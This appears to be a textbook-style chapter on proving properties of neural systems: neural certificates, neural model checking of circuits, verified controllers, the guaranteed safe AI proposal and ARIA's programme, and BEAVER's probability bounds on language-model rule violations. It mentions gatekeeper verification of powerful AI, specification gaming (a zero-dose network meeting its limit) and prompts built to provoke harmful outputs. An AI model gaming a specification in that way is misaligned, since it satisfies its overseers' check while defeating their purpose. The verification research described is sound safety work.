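A neural network can also be part of a proof about another system. Researchers train the network to assign a number to every state of the system. Showing that these numbers meet certain conditions proves how the system behaves over time. The system may be a robot with a neural controller or a circuit that contains no neural network. Abate (2025) calls such arguments neural proofs in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*.

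Neural certificates suit systems that run indefinitely, such as an aircraft whose safety depends on a whole series of advisories. A solver can't examine an endless series of steps. The conditions on a certificate concern only one step, from any state to the next, but if they all hold, they prove a property of runs of any length.

### What each certificate proves

Here x′ is the state one step after x. If the system has a controller, the controller is part of the rule that determines x′.

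| Certificate | Conditions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: a set I of states | Every starting state is in I. If x is in I, so is x′. No unsafe state is in I. | Safety: the system never reaches an unsafe state |
| Barrier function h | h is at least 0 at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x′) ≥ 0. | Safety |
| Lyapunov function V, for a target state x* | V is continuous, 0 at x* and positive elsewhere. V(x′) < V(x) unless x = x*. | Stability: the state converges to x* |
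| Ranking function R | R is a whole number and never negative. Until the system reaches its goal, R(x′) ≤ R(x) − 1. | Eventual success: the system reaches its goal |

A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the invariant set I. A system that changes continuously has no next state, so the condition instead requires that h fall no faster than α·h(x), for some positive α. This limit shrinks to 0 as h approaches 0, so h never becomes negative if the system starts in I.

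The system x′ = 0.5x, with x between −1 and 1 and a target of 0, halves its state at each step. The function V(x) = |x| is 0 only at the target, and V(x′) = 0.5|x|, so V is a Lyapunov function. The absolute-value network from the earlier sections computes V exactly, so it serves as a proof that the system is stable. V is not a ranking function, because the state never reaches 0. From x = 0.8, for example, V falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. If the goal is instead to get within 0.1 of the target, a ranking function can count the steps left, which is 3 at x = 0.8.

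### Training a candidate and searching for a violation

Abate describes a loop between a learner, which guesses a certificate from sample runs, and a verifier, which looks for a state where the guess fails. Its name is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. For x′ = 0.5x it could go like this:

1. A simulated run from 0.8 gives the states 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and so two training pairs.
2. The learner trains V to make ReLU(V(x′) − V(x) + 0.1) zero on every pair, which means that V falls by at least 0.1. Suppose it finds V(x) = ReLU(x). This fits both pairs.
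3. The verifier asks a solver for an x other than 0 with V(0.5x) ≥ V(x). The solver reports SAT with x = −0.6, where V is 0 both before and after the step.
4. The learner adds the pair (−0.6, −0.3) to its data. The loss on this pair is 0.1, so V has to change. Suppose training now finds V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|.
5. A violation would now need 0.5|x| ≥ |x| with x other than 0. The solver reports UNSAT, and V is a proof.

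If the system were x′ = 1.2x, no candidate would pass and the loop would never end. But a loop that keeps failing doesn't show that the system is unstable, because the candidates may be too simple or the training too weak.

### Why an unreadable proof is enough

The neurons in V have no known meaning, unlike the variables in Hoare's division program, but the proof doesn't depend on what they mean. The solver's last UNSAT answer establishes that the conditions hold for every state, however the learner found V. If the solver is sound, bad training data can't lead to a false proof, though it can waste time.

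The user still has to trust the solver's UNSAT answer or get a checkable proof of it, like the ones Marabou produces. Rounding is less of a problem for V than for deployed networks, because V never has to run on the finished device and its designers can define it in exact integer arithmetic. The gap between real and floating-point arithmetic remains for a neural controller, which has to run on the device.

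### Proofs about hardware designs

Model checking determines whether every run of a system satisfies a temporal logic formula. Conventional model checkers explore the possible states symbolically and can take days on even a small circuit module. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) instead trained ranking functions on random runs of the circuit and used a solver to check them over a single step.

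One of their examples is a controller for a buffer that fills from 0 to 7 packets, empties again, and repeats. Part of the specification is that the buffer becomes full again and again. In a violation, the buffer would at some point stop ever being full, so the rank has to fall at every step where the buffer isn't full. The ranks are:

| Buffer | Rank |
|---|---|
| 6 packets, emptying | 14 |
| 1 packet, emptying | 9 |
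| Empty | 8 |
| 1 packet, filling | 7 |
| 6 packets, filling | 2 |
| Full | 1 |

The rank is one more than the number of steps until the buffer is next full. It jumps from 1 back to 14 just after the buffer is full, which is allowed because that step can't be part of the violation. A network with five inputs and three hidden units is enough for this example.

In their main experiments, Giacobbe and colleagues used networks with hidden layers of 8 and 5 units on 194 tasks from ten standard designs, with five hours per task. Their method solved 180 tasks. The academic tools ABC and nuXmv solved 57 and 117, and the better of two commercial tools solved 156. With eight minutes per task, their method solved as many as nuXmv did with five hours. It failed on all ten tasks for a display controller because training got stuck before the loss reached zero.

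Giacobbe and colleagues argue that checking a certificate is much simpler than solving the whole problem directly. Still, on 97% of the tasks, checking took longer than training. The random runs covered the circuits so well that only four tasks needed retraining after a counterexample.

A ranking function alone can't prove every specification. Suppose a counter starts at 0, signal a is on while the count is below 60, and signal b is on when it is exactly 60. The specification is that a stays on until b comes on. A run that started at 61 would break it, because both signals would be off. The circuit never starts there, but the proof needs an invariant to exclude such states. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) combined the invariant and the ranking function in one network. The states for which the network outputs a value up to some threshold form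 the invariant, and the value also serves as their rank. In the example, until b comes on, the rank is 61 minus the count.

They also replaced gradient descent with a constraint solver, which finds whole-number weights that fit all the examples or reports that none exist within the allowed range. The loop starts with no data and learns only from counterexamples. If no weights fit, it enlarges the network. The table shows how many of the 634 tasks each tool solved within five hours per task. "Liveness" means that something good eventually happens.

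| Specification | Tasks | New method | 2024 method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | – | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 172 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | – | 154 | 129 | 96 |

Conventional tools are still better at specifications that involve only safety, for which they have been tuned for decades. On tasks that combined safety and liveness, the new method was at least 100 times faster than the best competing tool for 43% of them, and for 18% every other tool timed out. The new method's failures are concentrated in particular designs. On one load-and-store circuit, it solved none of the 16 liveness tasks, while the 2024 method solved 15.

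Linear functions, which need no hidden layer, were enough for 48% of all the tasks, and adding hidden units raised this to 87%. The designs are at textbook level, and Giacobbe and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other workloads.

### Lyapunov functions for neural controllers

For a robot, the usual aim is to prove stability from as many starting states as possible. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to its target. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. They build V from absolute values so that it is automatically 0 at the target and positive elsewhere, so they only have to verify that V decreases as the system runs.

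Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes of states, but the region of attraction is rarely a box. Earlier methods proved that V decreases throughout a box, then kept only the largest region of the form V(x) < c that fits inside it. Yang, Dai and colleagues check a weaker condition:

```
for every x in the box:
    V(x) ≥ ρ
    or  ( V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)  and  x′ is in the box )
```

Here κ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. If V(x) is below ρ, the next state is in the box and has a lower V, so the same argument applies to the following step. The system can therefore never leave the region, and V shrinks towards 0.

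In the paper's example, each step multiplies both coordinates of a point by 0.9, the box is the square from −1 to 1, and V is the sum of the squared coordinates. The older approach certifies only the disc of radius 1, which covers 79% of the square. The new condition certifies the whole square, because every step from a point in the square ends in the square.

The method also covers robots that can't measure their whole state. One test uses a pendulum whose sensor reports the angle but not the speed, and whose motor is limited to a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. A second network estimates the missing speed, and the proof covers the controller, the estimator and V together. Another test uses a drone that moves in a vertical plane. To the researchers' knowledge, these were the first formal guarantees of this kind. During training, they searched for violations with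 gradient-based attacks, which take little compute, and they ran α,β-CROWN only at the end.

States near the target are the hardest to verify. In the system x′ = 0.5x, suppose a verifier checks the range from −0.01 to 0.01. V(x′) lies between 0 and 0.005 and V(x) between 0 and 0.01, so these ranges alone don't rule out a rise in V of up to 0.005. Splitting the range into smaller pieces doesn't help, because some piece always contains 0. For continuous-time systems, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* recommends leaving out a small region around the target. The proof then shows that the system enters this region and stays there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the target.

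### Computing where a controlled system can go

Another way to verify a controller is to calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in, one control period at a time. This needs no certificate, but it covers only a fixed stretch of time. Most tools for neural controllers in ARCH-COMP, a competition that doesn't rank its entrants, work this way. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table gives some of the times for successful proofs, and a dash means no proof.

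| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | – | 67 s | 825 s |
| Drone reaches and holds an altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s | – |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | – |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docks within a speed limit | – | – | – |

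The results are almost unchanged from 2025. No controller has more than about a thousand units or five hidden layers, which makes them much smaller than many networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. Controllers are harder to verify because they run repeatedly, and each step starts from a set that is already slightly too large. On the docking benchmark, simulations stay well behaved while the set CORA calculates grows rapidly. JuliaReach could prove the docking property only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

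For the robot, the robust version learned from whole sets of states instead of single points, which cut CORA's time by a factor of about 180.

One benchmark uses a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below and must stay at least 100 feet away vertically. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the allowed accelerations, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer, only the slowest of these descents is safe. Neither proof establishes the full specification, which covers every mixture of choices.

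### What the proof assumes about the dynamics

Every condition on a certificate involves the next state, x′, so checking the certificate requires a rule for computing x′. A digital circuit's design is itself an exact rule. For a machine, the rule is a set of equations, and whether they match the real machine has to be checked separately. For example, the single-pendulum benchmark in ARCH-COMP sets friction to 0 and gravity to 1.

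Whether a system meets its specification can depend on when its controller updates. In that benchmark, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. Three tools proved that the system meets the specification. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that respond continuously, and it found a violation under that assumption.

Sometimes a network also replaces the equations. Kaulen and colleagues describe a stability benchmark from the main verification competition in which a small ReLU network stands in for the physics of a drone, so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark was still in use in 2026. A proof on this benchmark applies to an approximation of the drone's equations. *Hyperlyve* (2026) avoids this approximation by proving stability for the exact nonlinear equations in continuous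 time, but it still requires the equations to be known.

If the equations are only approximate, a proof can include an error term. Suppose x′ = 0.5x + w, where w is an unknown error of at most 0.1 in either direction. With V(x) = |x|, we get V(x′) ≤ 0.5·V(x) + 0.1. A state within 0.2 of the target stays within 0.2, and from x = 1 the bound falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on towards 0.2. The state may not converge to 0, but it remains bounded. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a general version of this condition, in which the verifier treats w as an extra input. Someone still has to choose the bound on w. If the real error can reach 0.3, the proof for 0.1 no longer applies, and the state can settle as far as 0.6 from the target.

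## Specifying the world outside the network

A proof about a controller needs equations for the machine it controls. Many requirements also involve things that nobody can describe with equations. For example, a network that drives a car from camera images may be required to slow down for a stop sign. The network's input is a list of pixel values, so a specification can refer to any pixel but has no symbol for a stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a pixel-level definition would have to capture every position, shape and angle in which a stop sign can appear.

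### A second network as the missing word

Xie and his co-authors propose training a second network, g, whose only task is to detect stop signs. The specification then uses g's output. If f is the driving network, the rule becomes:

```
for every image x:  g(x) = "yes"  ⇒  f(x) = "decelerate"
```

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network and the method neuro-symbolic verification. Unlike a semantic encoding, which interprets the units inside the network under test, g interprets that network's input. The verifier joins f and g into one network, as in the circuit proofs, and searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything other than "decelerate". This search requires no new kind of constraint, so they could build their tool with small changes to Marabou.

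None of their experiments involved driving, and the closest test used a detector for one kind of traffic sign and a general classifier of signs. The tool had to prove that whenever the detector outputs "yes", the classifier gives that sign's label. The networks were tiny. They took images of 16 by 16 pixels and had three hidden layers, of 12 units in the classifier and 5 in the detector. The tool proved the property for every sign classifier. On handwritten digits, it timed out once and found counterexamples to the same kind of property in every other case. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the sign images explains the difference. A property of this form is also true if the detector never outputs "yes", so someone should check that it sometimes does.

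A specification network can also exclude unrealistic inputs. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly on images unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues used one to limit a specification to images that the autoencoder reproduces well. The counterexamples they show resemble digits. Without this condition, none of the counterexamples they found looked close to the original data, and many were random noise.

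### What the proof inherits from the second network

Suppose a verifier proves the stop-sign rule. What the proof guarantees for a particular image depends on g:

| Image | Output of g | Guarantee about f |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign that g detects | yes | decelerates |
| Stop sign that g misses | no | none |
| Red billboard that g mistakes for a stop sign | yes | decelerates for no reason |

The driving network can therefore fail to slow down only for signs that g misses:

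```
share of stop signs at which f fails to slow down  ≤  share of stop signs that g misses
```

If g misses one sign in 1,000, f fails on at most one in 1,000. But the figure for g must come from testing it on photographs, so the conclusion is statistical even though the inequality is proved. One could also test f directly on the same photographs, and it would fail on no more of them than g did, so for a single driving network the proof adds little to an estimate of the error rate.

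The proof is more useful if someone has tested g much more thoroughly than a manufacturer could test each new f. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could supply specification networks as references. The reference's test results would then apply to every driving network proven to agree with it.

The two networks may also make the same mistakes. If both learned only from photographs taken in daylight, both might miss signs at night, and the verifier would find no violation. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data and preferably giving it a different architecture. Verifying g itself would require a definition of a stop sign, which is what g was supposed to replace. appliedAI's *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, a short review of the method, calls defining, training and verifying these networks a separate challenge. According to the review,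 the largest problem is poor scalability.

### From metres to normalized numbers

Other requirements concern quantities that people can define, such as position and speed. However, engineers usually rescale these quantities before giving them to a network, because networks learn best from numbers in a standard range. The solver's query therefore uses the rescaled numbers instead of the metres in the engineer's requirement.

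Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, give the example of a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. At each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A network receives the last two readings, s_new and s_old, and outputs a change y in the car's sideways velocity. It has to satisfy this requirement:

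```
if    −3.25 ≤ s_new ≤ 3.25  and  −3.25 ≤ s_old ≤ 3.25
then  −1.25 < y + 2·s_new − s_old < 1.25
```

To see why this keeps the car on the road, let p_new and p_old be the car's true positions. If the wind and the steering stayed the same, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last one and end up at 2·p_new − p_old. The network's output adds y to this, and the wind adds at most 1 in either direction. Using readings instead of true positions introduces an error of at most 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the same argument applies to the following step. The requirement therefore covers runs of any length even though it is about one step, as the conditions on a barrier function do.

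The network doesn't receive metres, though. The software first converts readings from the range −4 to 4 into numbers x between 0 and 1, so s = 8x − 4. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the expression in the second line becomes y + 16·x_new − 8·x_old − 4. Marabou therefore has to search for violations of two kinds:

```
0.09375 ≤ x_new ≤ 0.90625  and  0.09375 ≤ x_old ≤ 0.90625
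and either  y + 16·x_new − 8·x_old ≤ 2.75
or          y + 16·x_new − 8·x_old ≥ 5.25
```

If both searches return UNSAT, the network meets the requirement. But an engineer who knows the road would not recognize the requirement in these numbers, or notice a mistake in the conversion.

The complete proof has three steps:

1. Any controller that meets the requirement in metres keeps the car on the road.
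2. Any network that passes the rescaled queries meets the requirement in metres.
3. This particular network passes the rescaled queries.

Theorem provers are good at the first step, and neural network verifiers at the third. There is no practical method for the second step, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap. Neural network verifiers can't analyze arbitrary conversion code. In a theorem prover, someone would have to write out the rescaled property by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs.

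Vehicle is a specification language designed to close this gap. The user writes the requirement once, in metres, together with the conversion. Vehicle's compiler does the algebra above, negates the requirement and produces the queries for Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. The compiler also uses the specification to generate a loss function for training the network and a statement for a theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda, a theorem prover, that the translations for training and for Marabou are sound.

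Vehicle can't express the stop-sign rule, because the user still has to supply a definition. Daggitt and colleagues note that this makes Vehicle hard to apply to vision or language. Vehicle also can't verify anything that Marabou can't, so the final queries have to be linear.

### A proof about a drug-dosing device

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) applies Vehicle to a simulated medical device that gives the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. A network chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The aim is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, C_safe.

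The proof uses a standard, simplified model of the body as a single volume of blood, V. A dose D that the patient received a time t ago contributes a concentration of

```
C(D, t) = D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))
```

where ka and ke are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The contribution rises to a peak at time t* = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke) and then falls. Adding the contributions of all the doses gives the total concentration.

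**The property of the network.** For every allowed input, the dose must not be negative, and it must satisfy

```
current concentration + C(dose, t*)  ≤  C_safe
```

For example, if ka = 3.5 and ke = 4.5, a dose adds at most about 0.32·D/V to the concentration. If the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 12, the network can choose a D/V of up to about 24.8. The exact peak may involve irrational numbers, so Marabou uses upper and lower bounds on the exponentials, and the theorem prover Rocq checks those bounds. Marabou proved the property for a network trained with Vehicle's loss function, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs.

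In the whole system, if the concentration starts between 0 and C_safe, it always stays in that range, however many doses the patient receives. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and works by induction on the number of doses. Suppose the claim holds up to the next dose. From then on, the contributions of the earlier doses only fall, so the total can never exceed the concentration at the time of the new dose plus that dose's peak. The network's property keeps this sum at or below C_safe. The argument requires the device to wait at least t* between doses, because otherwise an earlier contribution could still be rising.

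Rocq never examines the network's weights. The file that Vehicle generates for Rocq declares the network as a function with unknown contents and adds Marabou's result as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. The user therefore has to trust Marabou and the Vehicle compiler as well as Rocq. Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace the axiom with a checkable proof, like those Marabou can already produce for some queries. Vehicle also stores a digital fingerprint of the network file so it can detect whether someone has retrained the network since the verification.

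This theorem holds over unlimited time, unlike most results in ARCH-COMP. To the researchers' knowledge, it is the first such result for a continuous system with a neural controller in a general-purpose theorem prover. However, the theorem applies to a patient only if the simplified model is accurate enough and the rates are right. The Rocq proof holds for any positive ka and ke that differ, but Marabou's result holds only for the values the user gave it.

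The theorem also rules out only overdoses. A network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy the specification and leave the infection untreated.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The dosing proof combines a description of the body, a limit and a proof that the system respects the limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same combination for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. The 17 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

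- **A world model** predicts how the AI system's outputs would affect the world, and how uncertain those predictions are.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and his co-authors rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Specifications range from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want. The dosing limit fits level 3, a hand-written specification of a limited property. Logical formulas that use neural networks for some concepts, as in the stop-sign rule, fit level 4.

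The verifier can check an AI system's output, such as a plan or a program, instead of the network that produced it, which could avoid the size limits of neural network verifiers. One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification would reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The system would have to show that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a set bound.

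### What ARIA has funded

Safeguarded AI is the largest effort to build such tools that is directly linked to the 2024 proposal. It is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan had three parts: tools for mathematical modelling and proof, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use them, and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for the applications part. The programme also aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

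ARIA has since changed most of this plan. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it dropped the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for that part to the tools. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help.

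It later cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical systems and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that developers had been expected to keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available, but the pace of progress had proved this wrong. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also judges that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

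As of December 2026, ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure, including code on Android devices and software that contains AI agents. The open-source toolkit is still under development, and the programme ends in late 2027. The earlier projects on physical systems will continue until their planned end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

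The new focus avoids some of the hardest modelling problems. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its programming language, which give researchers a precise starting description, although they still have to decide what an attacker can do. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software already withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The main obstacle was that the effort of writing proofs grew too quickly with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI to change this. She argues that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully.

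### Is an adequate world model possible?

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complex and chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A specification proved for n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. With an error probability of one in 1,000 per step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% probability that the specification holds. Raising that to 99% requires an error probability of about one in 100,000 per step.

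The second reply is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. Even if this is true, it may not help the verifier, because an AI system could predict the world well using knowledge that nobody knows how to extract in a readable form. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

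They suggest instead that the proof should cover every human behaviour in a given set. A proof about a car could allow for a pedestrian walking in any direction at any moment. The guarantee would then not depend on predicting what the pedestrian will do, but the car might have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, which helps outsiders find and challenge bad ones. But it doesn't follow that anyone can write a good enough model for an AI system that deals with the whole economy.

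### Can anyone define harm?

The other main objection is that some requirements are hard to specify formally. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

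A measurable substitute may not work either. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The zero-dose network is a simple example. Keeping the concentration below a limit usually goes with keeping the patient safe, but a system can stay below the limit by giving no treatment. The better a system is at finding such solutions, the more accurate the specification has to be.

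Dalrymple and colleagues reply that researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm based on cause and effect, and that narrow applications can use narrower definitions. A specification can also be stricter than necessary, as long as everything it permits is safe. AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict.

Another suggestion is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. For a car, we can define a collision even though nobody can define correct object recognition. The requirement on the vision network then no longer has to mention "stop sign" or "pedestrian". But proving that the car avoids collisions still requires assumptions about how camera images relate to the objects on the road, so part of the missing definition has to be included in the world model.

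They also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty is not specific to theirs. This is largely true of training, which needs an objective. But a tester can notice a harmful answer that nobody had thought to define, whereas a proof covers only the harms that the specification includes.

For some tasks, a short specification is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give two examples, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens. They see these as useful first steps, even if the most ambitious versions of the proposal turn out to be infeasible.

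## Bounding the probability that a language model breaks a rule

Some rules for a language model can be stated briefly, such as a ban on revealing any email address from a given list. But the model gives every possible response a probability, normally above zero, and the software picks one at random, so nobody can prove that the model will always follow such a rule. One can still try to prove how likely the model is to break it.

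Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a language model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, will give about one harmful response a day. Checking one answer per question reveals little about such risks. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

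### The tree of responses

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the prompt and the tokens written so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which can contain more than 100,000 tokens. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

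The possible responses form a tree. Its root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10 billion branches after two tokens, but almost all of them have negligible probability.

Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a verifier that explores the probable part of this tree for one prompt. The rule takes the form of an oracle, a deterministic program that reads a finished response and returns "complies" or "violates". An oracle can be a search for forbidden strings or a trained classifier. At any point in the search, the total probability of 1 has three parts, for example:

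```
proved compliant   0.70
proved violating   0.12
unresolved         0.18
```

The language model therefore complies with a probability between 0.70 and 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88. If the requirement is at least 0.9, the language model falls short even if every unresolved response complies, and BEAVER certifies such a prompt as risky. It certifies a prompt as safe if the lower bound reaches 0.9, and leaves it undecided if 0.9 lies between the bounds. "Safe" is a weak guarantee here, since up to one response in ten may still break the rule.

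### How BEAVER searches the tree

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Take the most probable unresolved branch.
2. If it is a finished response, give it to the oracle and add its probability to the compliant or the violating total.
3. If it is unfinished, run the language model once and replace the branch with its continuations.

It stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of forward passes.

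Suresh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language model that writes shell commands. The prompt asks for a list of all files in a folder, and the rule forbids `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) and any access to the password file. The first forward pass gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, `chmod` 0.05, `cat` 0.05 and an empty response 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.08, the search continues as follows:

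| Forward pass | Branch expanded | Responses checked afterwards | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `ls` (0.60) | – | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` (0.36) | `ls -la` (0.30) and `ls` (0.18) comply | 0.48 to 1 |
| 4 | `echo` (0.15) | – | 0.48 to 1 |
| 5 | `rm` (0.12) | – | 0.48 to 1 |
| 6 | `echo ~` (0.10) | – | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `rm -rf` (0.10) | `echo ~` (0.10) complies | 0.58 to 1 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` (0.09) | `rm -rf /home` (0.09) violates | 0.58 to 0.91 |

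The prompt remains undecided because 0.9 lies just inside the interval. But no continuation can undo a violation of this rule, so BEAVER could have stopped exploring a branch as soon as it contained `rm` or `chmod`. That would have avoided three forward passes and added the full 0.17 probability on those two branches to the violating total. The upper bound would then have been 0.83, below 0.9, and the prompt would have been classified as risky.

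Real vocabularies are too large for BEAVER to keep every continuation, so at each step it keeps no more than the 500 most likely tokens. It counts the probability of the discarded tokens as unresolved.

### Why the bounds hold

Every possible response is either one the oracle has checked or a continuation of exactly one unresolved branch. A branch's probability equals the total probability of the responses below it, provided that generation always ends, which a length limit ensures. Expanding a branch only divides its probability among its continuations, so the three totals always add up to 1 and the bounds are valid no matter when the search stops.

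This is branch and bound again, with probabilities instead of linear bounds. It requires no knowledge of how the network works, unlike the proofs derived from the weights of small transformers.

BEAVER also runs the network in its usual floating-point arithmetic, so there is no separate real-valued network to account for. However, the same network can return slightly different probabilities between runs. When Suresh and colleagues repeated a run of 300 prompts with the same settings, between three and six verdicts changed. Each proof therefore holds for the probabilities the software returned in one particular run.

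Always expanding the most probable branch reaches a tolerance of 0.08 in the fewest forward passes possible for a verifier of this kind. Any such verifier has to expand every unfinished branch with a probability above 0.08. A continuation is never more probable than the branch it extends, so a search that takes the most probable branch first expands only these branches. In the example there are eight, including the root, so the search needs eight forward passes.

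Another order may still settle more prompts. Suresh and colleagues tried one that favours parts of the tree where violations have already been found. On one code-writing test it left 114 of 300 prompts undecided, compared with 124 for the standard order, but it used 30% more forward passes.

### Results on five language models

The revised version of the paper, from November 2026, covers five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks:

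- **Privacy.** The language model has to complete a list of names and email addresses. A response violates the rule if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails.
- **Secure code.** The language model continues a C or C++ program that breaks off just before an insecure line. The oracle looks for known insecure patterns.
- **Toxicity.** The language model finishes a sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the text after every token. A score of 0.5 or more is a violation.

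Responses could have up to 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the other tasks. Each prompt came with instructions designed to provoke a violation, so the results don't describe ordinary use. The table adds up the verdicts for all five language models, with 300 prompts each. The last two columns compare BEAVER with a verifier that draws complete responses at random.

| Task | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Undecided with random draws | Risky prompts relative to random draws |
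|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 768 | 641 | 91 (6%) | 96 (6%) | equal |
| Secure code | 592 | 214 | 694 (46%) | 889 (59%) | 1.2 times |
| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 (21%) | 1,172 (78%) | 7.6 times |

A language model's size did not predict how safe it was. On the toxicity task, the model with 4 billion parameters was risky on 54 prompts and the one with 70 billion was risky on 279. The smallest model was also risky on 103 of the secure-code prompts, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

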